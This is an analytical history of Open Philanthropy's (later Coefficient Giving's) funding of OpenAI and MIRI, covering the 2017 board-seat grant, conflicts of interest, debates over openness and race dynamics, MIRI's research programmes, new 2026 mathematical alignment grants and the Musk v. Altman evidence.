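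Open Philanthropy expected several benefits from being close to OpenAI. It would learn more about AI research and get to know leading researchers. People who wanted to work on safety would have better career options at OpenAI and elsewhere. Karnofsky could also influence what OpenAI did. This last benefit was the least certain, because it depended on OpenAI's leaders listening to him. Open Philanthropy thought they would, because they shared its values and both organisations were in San Francisco, where some of their staff already knew each other. It also thought the two groups had started from different assumptions about AI risk, which would make their discussions more useful.

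Open Philanthropy thought general support for OpenAI would probably do some good by itself, but it wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". The grant could therefore fail to achieve its main purpose if the partnership didn't bring those benefits, even if OpenAI spent the money well.

In its published case for the grant, Open Philanthropy explained little about how the partnership would produce influence. A board seat gives its holder information and a vote, and a funder can also threaten to stop paying. But Open Philanthropy said it was comfortable with such a large grant partly because OpenAI had significant money from elsewhere. That money also meant OpenAI could have survived without a renewal, so Karnofsky would have to rely mostly on persuasion. Some people at OpenAI, including Amodei and Christiano, already argued for safety, so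 the seat's counterfactual impact was whatever Karnofsky could add to their efforts.

### Why $30 million?

Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise people. It wrote that explaining its full thinking would be prohibitively difficult, and offered a few notes instead.

The most important assumption concerned timing. A year before the grant, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. Open Philanthropy thought its work on AI would matter far more if that happened, and that OpenAI would then be fairly likely to have much more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. If "fairly likely" means 50 per cent, the chance of both is about 5 per cent, without accounting for whether one board member could change OpenAI's decisions. A hits-based funder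 can accept such odds when the stakes are this high.

Another reason was that Open Philanthropy found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead. A particular line of research might be useful in only one kind of future, whereas a close relationship with a major laboratory could be useful in many. Open Philanthropy thought about field-building the same way.

These are reasons to want the relationship, but they don't explain why the grant should be $30 million instead of $5 million or $60 million. Open Philanthropy didn't publish an explanation of how the two sides arrived at the figure.

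### The original request and the personal ties

OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this grant instead. Paying for safety research alone would have reduced the risk of funding more powerful AI, but not eliminated it, since OpenAI could have moved its own money from safety to other work. It would probably also have given Open Philanthropy less say in how OpenAI was run. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted that say, so its choice was consistent with its reasoning, but the choice made the grant depend on the least certain part of the case for it.

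Open Philanthropy disclosed several personal ties to OpenAI. Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

Ties like these can distort judgement even when everyone is honest. People tend to trust their friends' opinions of an employer, and they hear the arguments for it more often than the arguments against. It is also awkward to turn down an organisation where a housemate works, and more awkward to criticise it later. In this case the ties affected specific parts of the argument. Open Philanthropy relied heavily on its technical advisers for the view that OpenAI was one of the two leading candidates, and two of the four advisers who had assessed MIRI the year before now worked at OpenAI. Friendship can also easily sway someone's view of whether OpenAI's leaders meant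 well and would listen. Karnofsky, who was to take the board seat, normally gave final approval to Open Philanthropy's grants together with Tuna.

Through the same ties, Karnofsky could learn a lot about OpenAI that an outsider could not, and, as with the MIRI review, there were few unconnected advisers to ask. He also said he had discussed the grant's advantages and disadvantages at length with MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and others, though he didn't report what they advised.

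Disclosing the ties alerts readers to possible bias, but it doesn't show them how far to discount the conclusion or correct any bias in the decision itself. To guard against bias, Open Philanthropy could have asked Karnofsky to leave the final approval to Tuna, or found someone without ties to argue against the grant. It didn't mention doing either. The ties don't show that the grant was a mistake, but they make Open Philanthropy's assurances less persuasive, and outsiders had to rely on those assurances more than usual because the organization had kept much of its reasoning private.

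### How Open Philanthropy planned to judge the grant

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a more thorough one after three years, when it would consider a renewal. It listed three sets of questions for following up:

- Had the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking?
- Was OpenAI still one of the few leading AI research groups, judged by its talent and its chance of making progress towards transformative AI?
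- How far did Open Philanthropy and OpenAI's leaders agree on the main issues concerning AI risk?

Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be doing much to reduce the risks, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it do so.

The question about concrete differences tests the main claim behind the grant, but only insiders could answer it well. Changed thinking is a much easier standard to meet, since a funder can learn a lot from a bad grant. OpenAI could do well on the second set of questions just by getting better at building powerful AI, which its critics considered the danger. Agreement with OpenAI's leaders is also ambiguous, because it could mean that Karnofsky had persuaded them or that they had persuaded him. None of the questions covered whether the grant had sped up AI development or intensified competition. Open Philanthropy also published no probabilities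 for this grant, so outsiders would have no forecast to compare with the result.

### Early objections to OpenAI's openness

The first well-known objections predate the grant and concern OpenAI's founding idea. At the launch, Altman said everything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. He and Musk thought it safer for many people to have AI than for one company to control it. Altman argued that if most people are good, their AIs can contain the occasional bad actor, but nothing can contain a single far more powerful system that goes wrong.

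Scott Alexander disagreed that same month in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Dr. Good's hope is to attract the best researchers and build a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes the designs, Dr. Amoral can copy them and switch on a dangerous system while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless developer sets the pace for everyone.

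This argument assumes that AI could go very quickly from harmless to superhuman and that such a system would be hard to control. Alexander accepted that if progress were slow and control easy, OpenAI's approach would make more sense. He still thought openness was a bad gamble, because a government would probably restrain a company using AI to gain too much power, whereas nobody could undo human extinction.

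Nick Bostrom's paper on openness in AI, which O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016) quoted, argued that sharing safety measures and goals was plausibly good, but that sharing source code and scientific results could tighten the competition around the time advanced AI arrived, making it less likely that any developer could both win the race and take precautions. According to *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016), AI safety researchers disagreed about openness, and many people had good reason to fear that a few developers would control advanced AI and choose its values.

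Karnofsky drew confidence from the willingness of OpenAI's founders to give up profits. But the philosopher Patrick Lin, quoted by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015), had pointed out that things can go wrong without a profit motive, and asked who would get to define a good outcome for humanity.

Open Philanthropy knew about the dispute over openness and listed Alexander's post among the sources for its grant page. It wrote that it had disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because keeping some breakthroughs secret might prove important. It added that OpenAI had since published material consistent with this view and that it no longer knew of any clear disagreement. That was a reasonable answer to Alexander, who had ended his essay by hoping that OpenAI would have a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. A board member responsible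 for safety could help create such a process, but a laboratory that keeps its results secret can still take part in a race.

### The dispute after the announcement

Ben Hoffman, a blogger who had once shared a house with Christiano, argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (April 2017) that if OpenAI's research did lead towards superintelligence, competition would make the work less safe. DeepMind had been far enough ahead to stop and check its work before doing anything dangerous. A credible rival would make that harder, since each side might skip safety checks for fear that the other would finish first.

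Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory's research was leading there. In that case, he argued, the grant diverted money and much of Karnofsky's time from groups that worked directly on alignment, and OpenAI would come to dominate the public image of AI safety, making those groups harder for newcomers to find. While his first argument implied that the grant was harmful, this one implied that Open Philanthropy had better options.

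The first argument is the more serious, and Open Philanthropy could have anticipated it. Karnofsky had warned in 2016 that institutions racing to deploy powerful AI might not take enough precautions, and that it would be easy to do harm in this field while trying to do good. The argument is also strongest in the scenario that Open Philanthropy used to justify the size of the grant. If transformative AI arrives within 20 years and OpenAI helps to build it, influence over OpenAI is most valuable, but intensifying the race also does the most damage.

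Still, much of Hoffman's case is against founding OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy hadn't done. That part counts against the grant only if the grant made OpenAI stronger. Hoffman addressed this in a second post, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). Some people had called the seat cheap, because $30 million was only 3 per cent of the money OpenAI expected to have eventually. Hoffman replied that if OpenAI barely needed the money, it must have wanted Open Philanthropy's endorsement. He worried that a year later, donors would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and assume that experts agreed it was making AI safer.

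One commenter doubted that OpenAI needed the endorsement, since it already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted. Another pointed out that donors had only pledged the billion dollars, so $30 million might be a much larger share of what OpenAI could actually spend. Hoffman answered that, if so, Open Philanthropy was substantially expanding an organisation that made AI more dangerous. The main harm therefore came from faster AI development if the money mattered a lot, and from the endorsement otherwise. He didn't show that either harm outweighed the value of a board seat, and Open Philanthropy hadn't published an estimate of either harm or of the seat's value.

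People also compared the grant with the $500,000 that MIRI had received. In a discussion of *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* on LessWrong, a forum with many users who worried about AI risk, one commenter suggested that OpenAI needed more because machine learning researchers cost more than mathematicians. Hoffman replied that Open Philanthropy had said it was buying influence, not paying for expansion. The published reasoning supports his reply, so salaries can't explain the gap.

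OpenAI had defenders too. One commenter on Hoffman's first post thought OpenAI's greatest long-term effect would be on the culture of AI research. The commenter expected a fairly large benefit from that and, at worst, modest harm from faster progress, but wasn't sure the grant was the best use of the money.

In June, someone at Open Philanthropy's research event asked Karnofsky whether OpenAI might directly contribute to a bad outcome. He said he had concerns and called the grant "a big risky swing". He said his aim was more to help determine what kind of organisation OpenAI became than to speed it up. He also rejected the idea that safety research was in a race with research that makes AI more powerful. He expected safety research to get easier as powerful AI came closer, and doubted that ten years of it would achieve much before then. For the time being, he thought it was more important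 to build a community of safety researchers and to work with a leading laboratory.

If Karnofsky was right, speeding up AI research in 2017 would do less harm than Hoffman feared, because the years it removed would have been the least productive for safety. But Karnofsky's view also implies that the last few years before transformative AI are the most valuable for safety, and Hoffman expected competing laboratories to rush during those years.

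## 2017 to 2026: MIRI's grants grow, its programme fails, and mathematics returns

In October 2017, seven months after its grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years for general support. This renewed the $500,000 grant from 2016 sooner than Open Philanthropy had expected. Two more general support grants followed.

| Award | Amount | Term | How Open Philanthropy chose the amount |
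|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Partly to signal its reservations |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | To cover about half of MIRI's budget |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Average of a committee's votes |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Average of a committee's votes |

The 2019 figure includes money that Open Philanthropy added that November. The last three grants total $14.1 million and all four total $14.6 million, a little under half of what OpenAI received, over about twice as many years. The gap had narrowed by 2020, when MIRI calculated that the new grant and the remainder of the 2019 one would bring in $4.38 million a year for two years, about 60 per cent of its expected budget. That annual amount was nearly three times the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had considered giving in 2016 and decided against.

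### One enthusiastic reviewer

Open Philanthropy said it increased its funding for MIRI in 2017 mainly because of a very positive review of logical induction, the result that MIRI had considered its best in 2016. The reviewer, whom Open Philanthropy didn't name, was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

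Logical induction treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a betting market. Each mathematical statement has a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The ticket's price is the probability that the reasoner gives the statement. MIRI required only that no trader who follows a reasonably fast computer program and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits. Suppose the tickets for "this digit of π is a 5" and "this digit of π is a 3" cost 60 cents each. A trader who sells both collects $1.20, will owe at most $1, and can do the same with other digits. Or suppose that tickets for a 5 cost 30 cents for digit after digit. A trader can keep selling them at a profit, because only about one in ten will pay out. Preventing both strategies requires prices that are logically consistent and follow observed patterns. MIRI's earlier methods had achieved these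 two properties only separately.

MIRI also found an algorithm that sets such prices. Roughly, it simulates more and more traders and chooses each day's prices so that the traders can't profit as a group. It is far too slow to use, and it guarantees sensible prices only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) called logical inductors a clue to why people say "probably" about mathematics, though not a full answer.

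The review filled a gap, because the outside reviewers in 2016 had never seen logical induction. But a funder that keeps looking for an enthusiast is likely to find one eventually. If each expert had a 10 per cent chance of liking a worthless result, and ten experts read it independently, the chance that at least one liked it would be 65 per cent. Open Philanthropy didn't say how many other experts it had asked.

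Judging the mathematics excellent also doesn't settle whether it will help anyone build safe AI, which was the advisers' main doubt. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this, and its advisers' views still left it sceptical of MIRI's research on balance. But it thought there was now a more robust case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, given how different it was from other safety work. That chance is enough for a hits-based funder, and Dewey's 10 per cent estimate also supported funding MIRI, though Dewey had used it to argue for sustaining MIRI, not expanding it.

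### The committee's averages

In 2019 Open Philanthropy had a committee decide how much to give several of its largest grantees in effective altruism, including MIRI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, staff and trusted outside advisers read material from the grantees and met to discuss it. Each member then voted on how to divide a set budget between the organisations and could choose to save some of it. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes.

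It preferred an average to a majority vote because it wanted to leave room for individual judgement. One enthusiastic member can then raise a grant without convincing the others. If four members would give an organisation $1 million and a fifth would give $16 million, the organisation gets $4 million, which none of them chose. This suits hits-based giving but makes the result hard to explain afterwards, because the members may have had quite different reasons.

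The explanations of the later grants are very short. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) says that Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that the committee's votes had set the amount. Open Philanthropy repeated this almost word for word for the $7.7 million grant. An outsider can't tell whether the grants increased because committee members had come to think better of MIRI, because they had more money to distribute, or because the other candidates needed less.

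The committee was comparing MIRI with other organisations in the effective altruism community, not with every university laboratory that might have tested neural networks for the same money. Its votes are therefore not evidence that Open Philanthropy had come to prefer mathematics to experiments.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it was highly uncertain about how much these organisations should get, and that it wasn't overseeing or vetting them as much as it wanted. It also thought individual donors sometimes overestimated how thorough its investigations were, which is a serious problem for a funder whose grants other people read as endorsements. The committee lasted until February 2022.

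### The unpublished programme

The favourable review concerned agent foundations, but much of the money paid for other research. MIRI (2017) told supporters that it was starting to explore new research directions while continuing its agent foundations agenda. Soares described the new work only in general terms, because MIRI had decided to keep most of its research private by default, fearing that its results might help others build dangerous AI sooner.

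The most ambitious part of MIRI's work was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, which repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Gradient descent works well, but it produces systems that even their designers don't understand. MIRI wanted an equally widely applicable method that would produce systems people could understand and direct. It didn't expect the method to be as efficient, and Soares warned that the method wouldn't be used to sort pictures of cats any time soon. MIRI was also trying to make parts of a system's thinking transparent and to study some of the deeper alignment problems by experiment.

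This meant writing a lot of software. Agent foundations had depended on a rare kind of mathematician, but the new programme could also use good engineers. MIRI could therefore turn money into research more easily.

Agent foundations was a set of mathematical problems, many of them public, whereas the 2017 programme was an attempt to find a different way of building AI. People often confuse the two, partly because they had the same purpose, which MIRI called "deconfusion". Soares said that anyone unexcited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the 2017 work either. He compared deconfusion to what mathematicians did for infinity. A ten-year-old who asks what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation is confused, and so were the best mathematicians of 1700, but a student today can learn concepts that remove the confusion. MIRI hoped to do the same for ideas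 such as optimisation and goals before anyone built a very powerful AI.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published in December 2020, Soares wrote that this attempt had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Progress was also too slow, given how soon they expected human-level AI. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others moved to different projects.

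MIRI said the programme had been its largest focus for several years. So Open Philanthropy had raised its support after a review of one kind of research, and MIRI had spent much of the money on another. General support allows this, and MIRI had announced the change before the October 2017 grant. But Open Philanthropy didn't mention the new programme in its published reasons for the three grants. MIRI had also given some warning before the 2020 grant, when it reported in December 2019 that progress was steady but its concrete results were disappointing.

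In 2016, Soares had hoped that basic research could help move the field towards AI that people understand. The 2017 programme was MIRI's most direct attempt to make that possible, and its failure supports those who doubted that such a small group could do it. It is much weaker evidence about the value of logical induction. Because MIRI published so little, other researchers can't check which of Soares's three explanations is right or learn which approaches to avoid.

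One of MIRI's researchers later came to doubt the secrecy. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that private research gets less feedback, which probably slows it down considerably. There had always been an idea at MIRI that something would happen if the researchers found a good enough result, but it was unclear to Demski what.

### What became of agent foundations

Work on agent foundations continued through 2020. MIRI thought its most interesting public work that year was Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" and Vanessa Kosoy's "infra-Bayesianism". Most models of an agent assume a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Garrabrant's theory lets the boundary depend on how one divides up the situation, which helps in describing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Kosoy's theory, developed with Alex Appel, covers a reasoner whose hypotheses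 may not include the true one. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning usually assumes that the truth is among the reasoner's hypotheses, but the real world is too complicated for any machine's hypotheses to describe exactly.

MIRI began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020. It started to shift towards policy and public communication in 2023, and set out the new strategy in 2024. At the end of that year, MIRI said that alignment research, both its own and others', had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It now thought that only an international effort by governments to suspend the most advanced AI research was likely to prevent a catastrophe.

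The agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI (2024), Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI considered changing the team's focus or keeping it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided to part ways with the team. A commenter on MIRI's June newsletter objected that a pause in AI development is useful because of what people do with the extra time, so if MIRI wanted a pause, it should still want someone to work on the problems the pause was for.

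Demski had no job and no grant yet, and opened an account on Patreon, a website for small regular donations. By January 2026 Demski had funding for 2025 and 2026, had produced two papers and had mentored four people in a research programme, according to *Understanding Trust Project Update* (Demski, 2026). The papers concern the old problem of how a system can trust a successor that it can't predict in detail. So the research continued, but on a much smaller scale than that of a team in an organisation with a $7 million budget.

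Some of the money that donors gave MIRI for research probably paid for its new strategy. MIRI attributed its healthy finances partly to major support in 2020 and 2021 and partly to doing less research, and it expected to finish 2024 with $16 million in reserve. Whether this makes the earlier grants look better depends on one's view of MIRI's campaign for a halt. But Open Philanthropy deserves little credit for foresight, because its stated reasons for the grants didn't include the possibility that MIRI would become an advocacy group.

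### Were the sceptics right?

In 2016 the four technical advisers thought that MIRI's research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, deep learning systems can do original mathematics, and MIRI's theories have had little visible influence on how companies build them. Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, co-founded a new research organisation called Resolution. In 2026 he and his co-founders wrote that none of the non-profits working on alignment theory had yet managed to affect how deep learning works in the most advanced systems. They had a motive to stress the failings of existing organisations because they were arguing for a new one, but few people would dispute the point.

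Soares and Yudkowsky now agree with the sceptics that agent foundations is unlikely to be ready in time, but not that experiments on neural networks were a better bet. In 2020 MIRI's research leaders were as pessimistic about most of the alternatives as about their own programme, and by 2024 MIRI thought the whole field was too slow. Their retreat is good evidence that MIRI's approach needed more time than it had, but it does little to show that spending the money on experiments would have prevented a catastrophe.

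In effect, Open Philanthropy defended the grants in 2017 as insurance. Almost everyone else in the field was working on something different, so if the mainstream approach turned out to be mistaken, MIRI's work might be one of the few alternatives. The grants could therefore have been worth making even if the mainstream approach proved sound. Dewey had expected the work to fall short about nine times in ten, so the lack of a breakthrough can't show that he or Open Philanthropy judged it badly.

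But research funded as insurance has to help if the danger it is meant to cover occurs. Here the danger was that powerful AI would arrive through deep learning and that experiments wouldn't be enough to make it safe. Researchers would then have quickly needed either a theory that applied to deep learning or a different way to build AI. Agent foundations didn't offer such a theory, and the 2017 programme failed to provide the alternative. The research would have been most useful if AI had developed slowly.

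MIRI's defenders can also point to people and ideas. When MIRI announced the team's departure, it said the team had produced some "stellar work". Resolution's founders list agent foundations among the subjects they are excited about, and expect that some of its deep ideas could be useful in present-day language models. They also mention open-source game theory, the study of how programs should behave when they can read each other's code. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced a paper on that subject by Andrew Critch, who co-founded an institute for mathematical safety research in 2026. Another MIRI researcher, Evan Hubinger, spent 2020 mentoring newcomers and comparing 11 proposals for making advanced AI safe, most of them meant for systems built by ordinary machine learning.

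This is a real benefit, but only part of it came from the larger grants. MIRI published logical induction in September 2016, Critch's result dates from the same year, and MIRI's best-known work on decision theory is older. If these are the ideas that lasted, they reflect well on the private donors who supported MIRI in its early years. The later grants helped pay for Cartesian frames, infra-Bayesianism and Hubinger's work, but MIRI had other supporters, so it is harder to say what would have happened to that work without Open Philanthropy.

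The secret programme also weakened the argument that the grants helped build the field. Engineers who spend several years on unpublished research can't easily build a reputation or teach outsiders what they have learned, and some of them could have worked on the safety of neural networks instead. The field was short of people, so their time may have been a greater loss than the money.

The first increase, in 2017, was defensible. Open Philanthropy had new evidence and explained it, and the sum was small compared with the OpenAI grant. The 2020 grant is harder to defend. By then, outsiders couldn't assess MIRI's main work and MIRI itself was disappointed with it, yet Open Philanthropy raised its annual support by more than half without giving a new reason. This criticism is about the size of the grant and how Open Philanthropy decided on it, so it would hold even if agent foundations had been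 an excellent thing to fund.

### $160 million for Resolution

In 2026 the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, returned to mathematics with far more money. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announced $160 million for Resolution, the funder's largest AI safety grant ever and about 11 times what it had given MIRI in those four grants. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on the organisation's success in hiring and its need for computing power.

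Resolution brings together researchers from the AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a non-profit that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to neural networks. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its founders believe that companies can see whether an AI behaves well in tests but have no principled reason to expect the same behaviour in situations they can't test. In an interview summarised by Reed, Irving argued that experiments on today's models can only provide evidence from systems less capable than a superintelligence.

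Soares had made much the same case for theory in 2017, but the theories are different. MIRI began with an ideal reasoner and asked how it ought to think, while Resolution begins with neural networks and the ways people train them. Researchers hope to use singular learning theory, for example, to find when in training an intervention would most influence what a network learns.

Resolution also studies debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks a winner. The hope is that a judge who couldn't spot a false claim alone can do so when an opponent points out the flaw. A theorist might prove that honesty is the best strategy in debate, but the proof is useless if training never gets the systems to play that well, so another theorist has to study how well training can teach them to play. Resolution aims to bring both kinds of work together and test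 the answers with experiments.

Resolution hopes to prove an "asymptotic" guarantee, meaning that with enough training and data, the chance of unsafe behaviour would fall to a tolerable level. Such a proof doesn't show how much is enough. Resolution plans to prove this under simplifying assumptions about the training process, rather than for actual neural networks, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. The gap between the assumptions and real training is smaller than the one between logical induction and a chatbot, but it is the same type of gap that worried Dewey, who asked whether a theory of ideal reasoning would apply to the systems people build.

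The founders' other argument, which wasn't available in 2017, is that AI can now do much of the research. They cite recent mathematics by the most advanced models, including the disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. They think theory suits automation because a proof is a better check on a machine's work than a promising experimental score. MIRI gave up on its programmes largely because they were too slow. If Resolution is right about automation, slowness becomes a much weaker objection, including to agent foundations. But its founders say that all of their bets could fail and that automation may not work in time, partly because some mistakes in judgement are very hard to catch.

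### An institute for mathematicians

The other new grant went to Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician who won the Fields Medal, his subject's highest honour, in July 2026. He announced that he would work on safety at OpenAI, and in September he and Critch founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Coefficient Giving provided the first $10 million. According to Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, the institute is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields, and will begin its first research semester in January 2027. The Logic reports that it will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area to work with people who develop the most advanced models. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that the institute plans to publish quickly,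 without academic peer review.

Tsimerman is unimpressed by current safety work. In Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026), he says developers ask a model to be nice, check whether it is, and more or less leave it at that if it stays nice for long enough. He would like tests under strict conditions, in which a model can't perform certain operations until another requirement is met, though he admits this is much easier said than done. In *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (2026), he argues more generally that mathematics is critical to a precise and rigorous understanding of a technology's foundations.

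None of this commits the institute to a particular theory, and the grant looks more like field-building than a bet on a research agenda. Dewey complained that MIRI's research problems attracted few AI researchers. A Fields medallist may be able to recruit mathematicians whom MIRI never could, particularly now that AI is solving problems they had hoped to solve themselves. Critch gives the institute a direct link to MIRI, but that doesn't mean its work is agent foundations.

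So Coefficient Giving hasn't reversed the judgement of 2016. Back then, the advisers objected to a theory with no clear connection to deep learning, and most of the new money is for theory about deep learning. Agent foundations is one of more than a dozen subjects in Resolution's plans, and might gain a little from Resolution's small budget for grants to others. But Coefficient Giving is now willing to spend more on theory and decides faster. MIRI's $500,000 in 2016 came only after a long investigation. In 2026, Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve Tsimerman's $10 million, and six weeks to approve Resolution's $160 million.

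It expects transformative AI soon, and a long investigation would take time the researchers need. But the new grants may be no easier to judge than MIRI's were. Resolution says it will either make progress towards reliable alignment or find evidence that alignment is hard, so almost any result could count as a success. The conditions on its last $52 million concern hiring and computing needs, not research results.

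## 2018 to 2026: the verdicts on the OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published any of its planned reviews of the $30 million grant to OpenAI, and it didn't renew the grant. Some observers have concluded that the partnership disappointed Open Philanthropy. A more mundane explanation is that Microsoft had by then put $1 billion into OpenAI, so a foundation's money mattered much less.

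Without the reviews, outsiders had to base their arguments on what OpenAI did later and a few remarks by Karnofsky. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has since given them better evidence: emails, tax returns and private notes from the period of the grant. Some of these became public before the case went to trial in the spring of 2026.

### From a charity to an $852 billion company

In August 2017 OpenAI's software beat top human players at the video game Dota 2. Altman later testified that this success convinced OpenAI it needed far more money for computing, according to Local News Matters (2026). The founders spent the next few weeks negotiating over a for-profit company, but the talks failed because Musk wanted majority ownership and control. Musk stopped his donations of $5 million a quarter and left the board in February 2018. The remaining directors, including Karnofsky, then approved a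 for-profit subsidiary.

OpenAI announced the subsidiary in March 2019. It capped what investors could earn, but according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling, they could collect more than $250 billion before the non-profit shared in the remaining profits. OpenAI also moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the new company. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT.

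Several senior people left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Seven former OpenAI leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic, which Fortune (2026) describes as a rival now heading, like OpenAI, for one of the largest share offerings ever. Karnofsky, by then Daniela's husband, gave up the board seat in 2021 because of the conflict of interest. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year.

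On 17 November 2023, four directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with them. The four were Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. He testified in 2026 that he had made the old board's departure a condition of his return. Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

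OpenAI then planned to end the non-profit's control of the subsidiary, but dropped the idea in May 2025 after former employees, Nobel laureates and others objected. Later that year it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still formally controls it. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that at the trial Musk's lawyer called this control nominal and said the foundation had hired its first employees only a month earlier. Altman, who runs both organisations, was asked whether he could fire himself and eventually answered that he had "no present intent of doing so".

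Musk's suit accused OpenAI's leaders of taking gifts meant for a charity and using them to enrich themselves. He lost on 18 May 2026 because the jury decided that he had sued too late (PBS, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), so the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI honored its commitments to its donors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported OpenAI's value that week as $852 billion.

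### What the money changed

The court documents make the grant look larger than it did in 2017, when people compared it with the billion dollars that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Most of that money never arrived. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) put its charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million, which makes the grant 22.5 per cent of the total. This figure is consistent with an earlier public statement by OpenAI that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. According to the January 2026 ruling, Musk gave about $38 million. Open Philanthropy thus gave nearly four-fifths as much as Musk, who told Altman in 2022 that he had provided almost all of OpenAI's earliest funding.

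The grant's share was probably higher at first. OpenAI's tax returns, summarised in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), show revenue of about $13 million in 2016 and $33 million in 2017. If the first $10 million arrived in 2017, it made up about 30 per cent of that year's revenue. OpenAI reportedly spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses, which implies total spending of about $32 million. The whole grant would have covered about eleven months of spending at that rate.

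Defenders of the grant often say that OpenAI would have existed anyway, which is true, since it was more than a year old when Open Philanthropy announced the grant. One defender, an investor who had sat on another AI laboratory's board and later discussed the history with Karnofsky, thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit arm before 2019. Alternatively, the original donors might have given more.

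But OpenAI also had to get far enough to interest Microsoft, and Altman's testimony on this supports the critics. He said the loss of Musk's donations left OpenAI with an extremely short financial runway, and that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then raised about $50 million from donors. A live report from the courtroom, *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, adds that OpenAI had hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and lists Good Ventures among its main donors. If the $50 million includes one year's instalment of the grant, Good Ventures supplied a fifth of it. Altman had a reason to stress the shortage, because OpenAI's defence was that donations could never have paid for its mission. But the tax returns also show that OpenAI had little to spare, and it is hard to see how it could have lost $10 million a year without cutting something.

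How much the $30 million grant mattered depends on how much luck AI research involves. One critic compared research to drawing balls from an urn. If each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a result that would attract a large investment, OpenAI had a 74 per cent chance of at least one such result with $133 million. Without the grant, it would have had $103 million and a 64 per cent chance. If it had really had the pledged billion, the grant would have made almost no difference. These odds are invented, but the example shows why it matters that the billion was mostly a promise. The investor replied that laboratories don't need one spectacular result, because they can raise smaller sums at lower valuations with a good team and modest progress. On this view, OpenAI would have accepted a worse deal and carried on without the grant.

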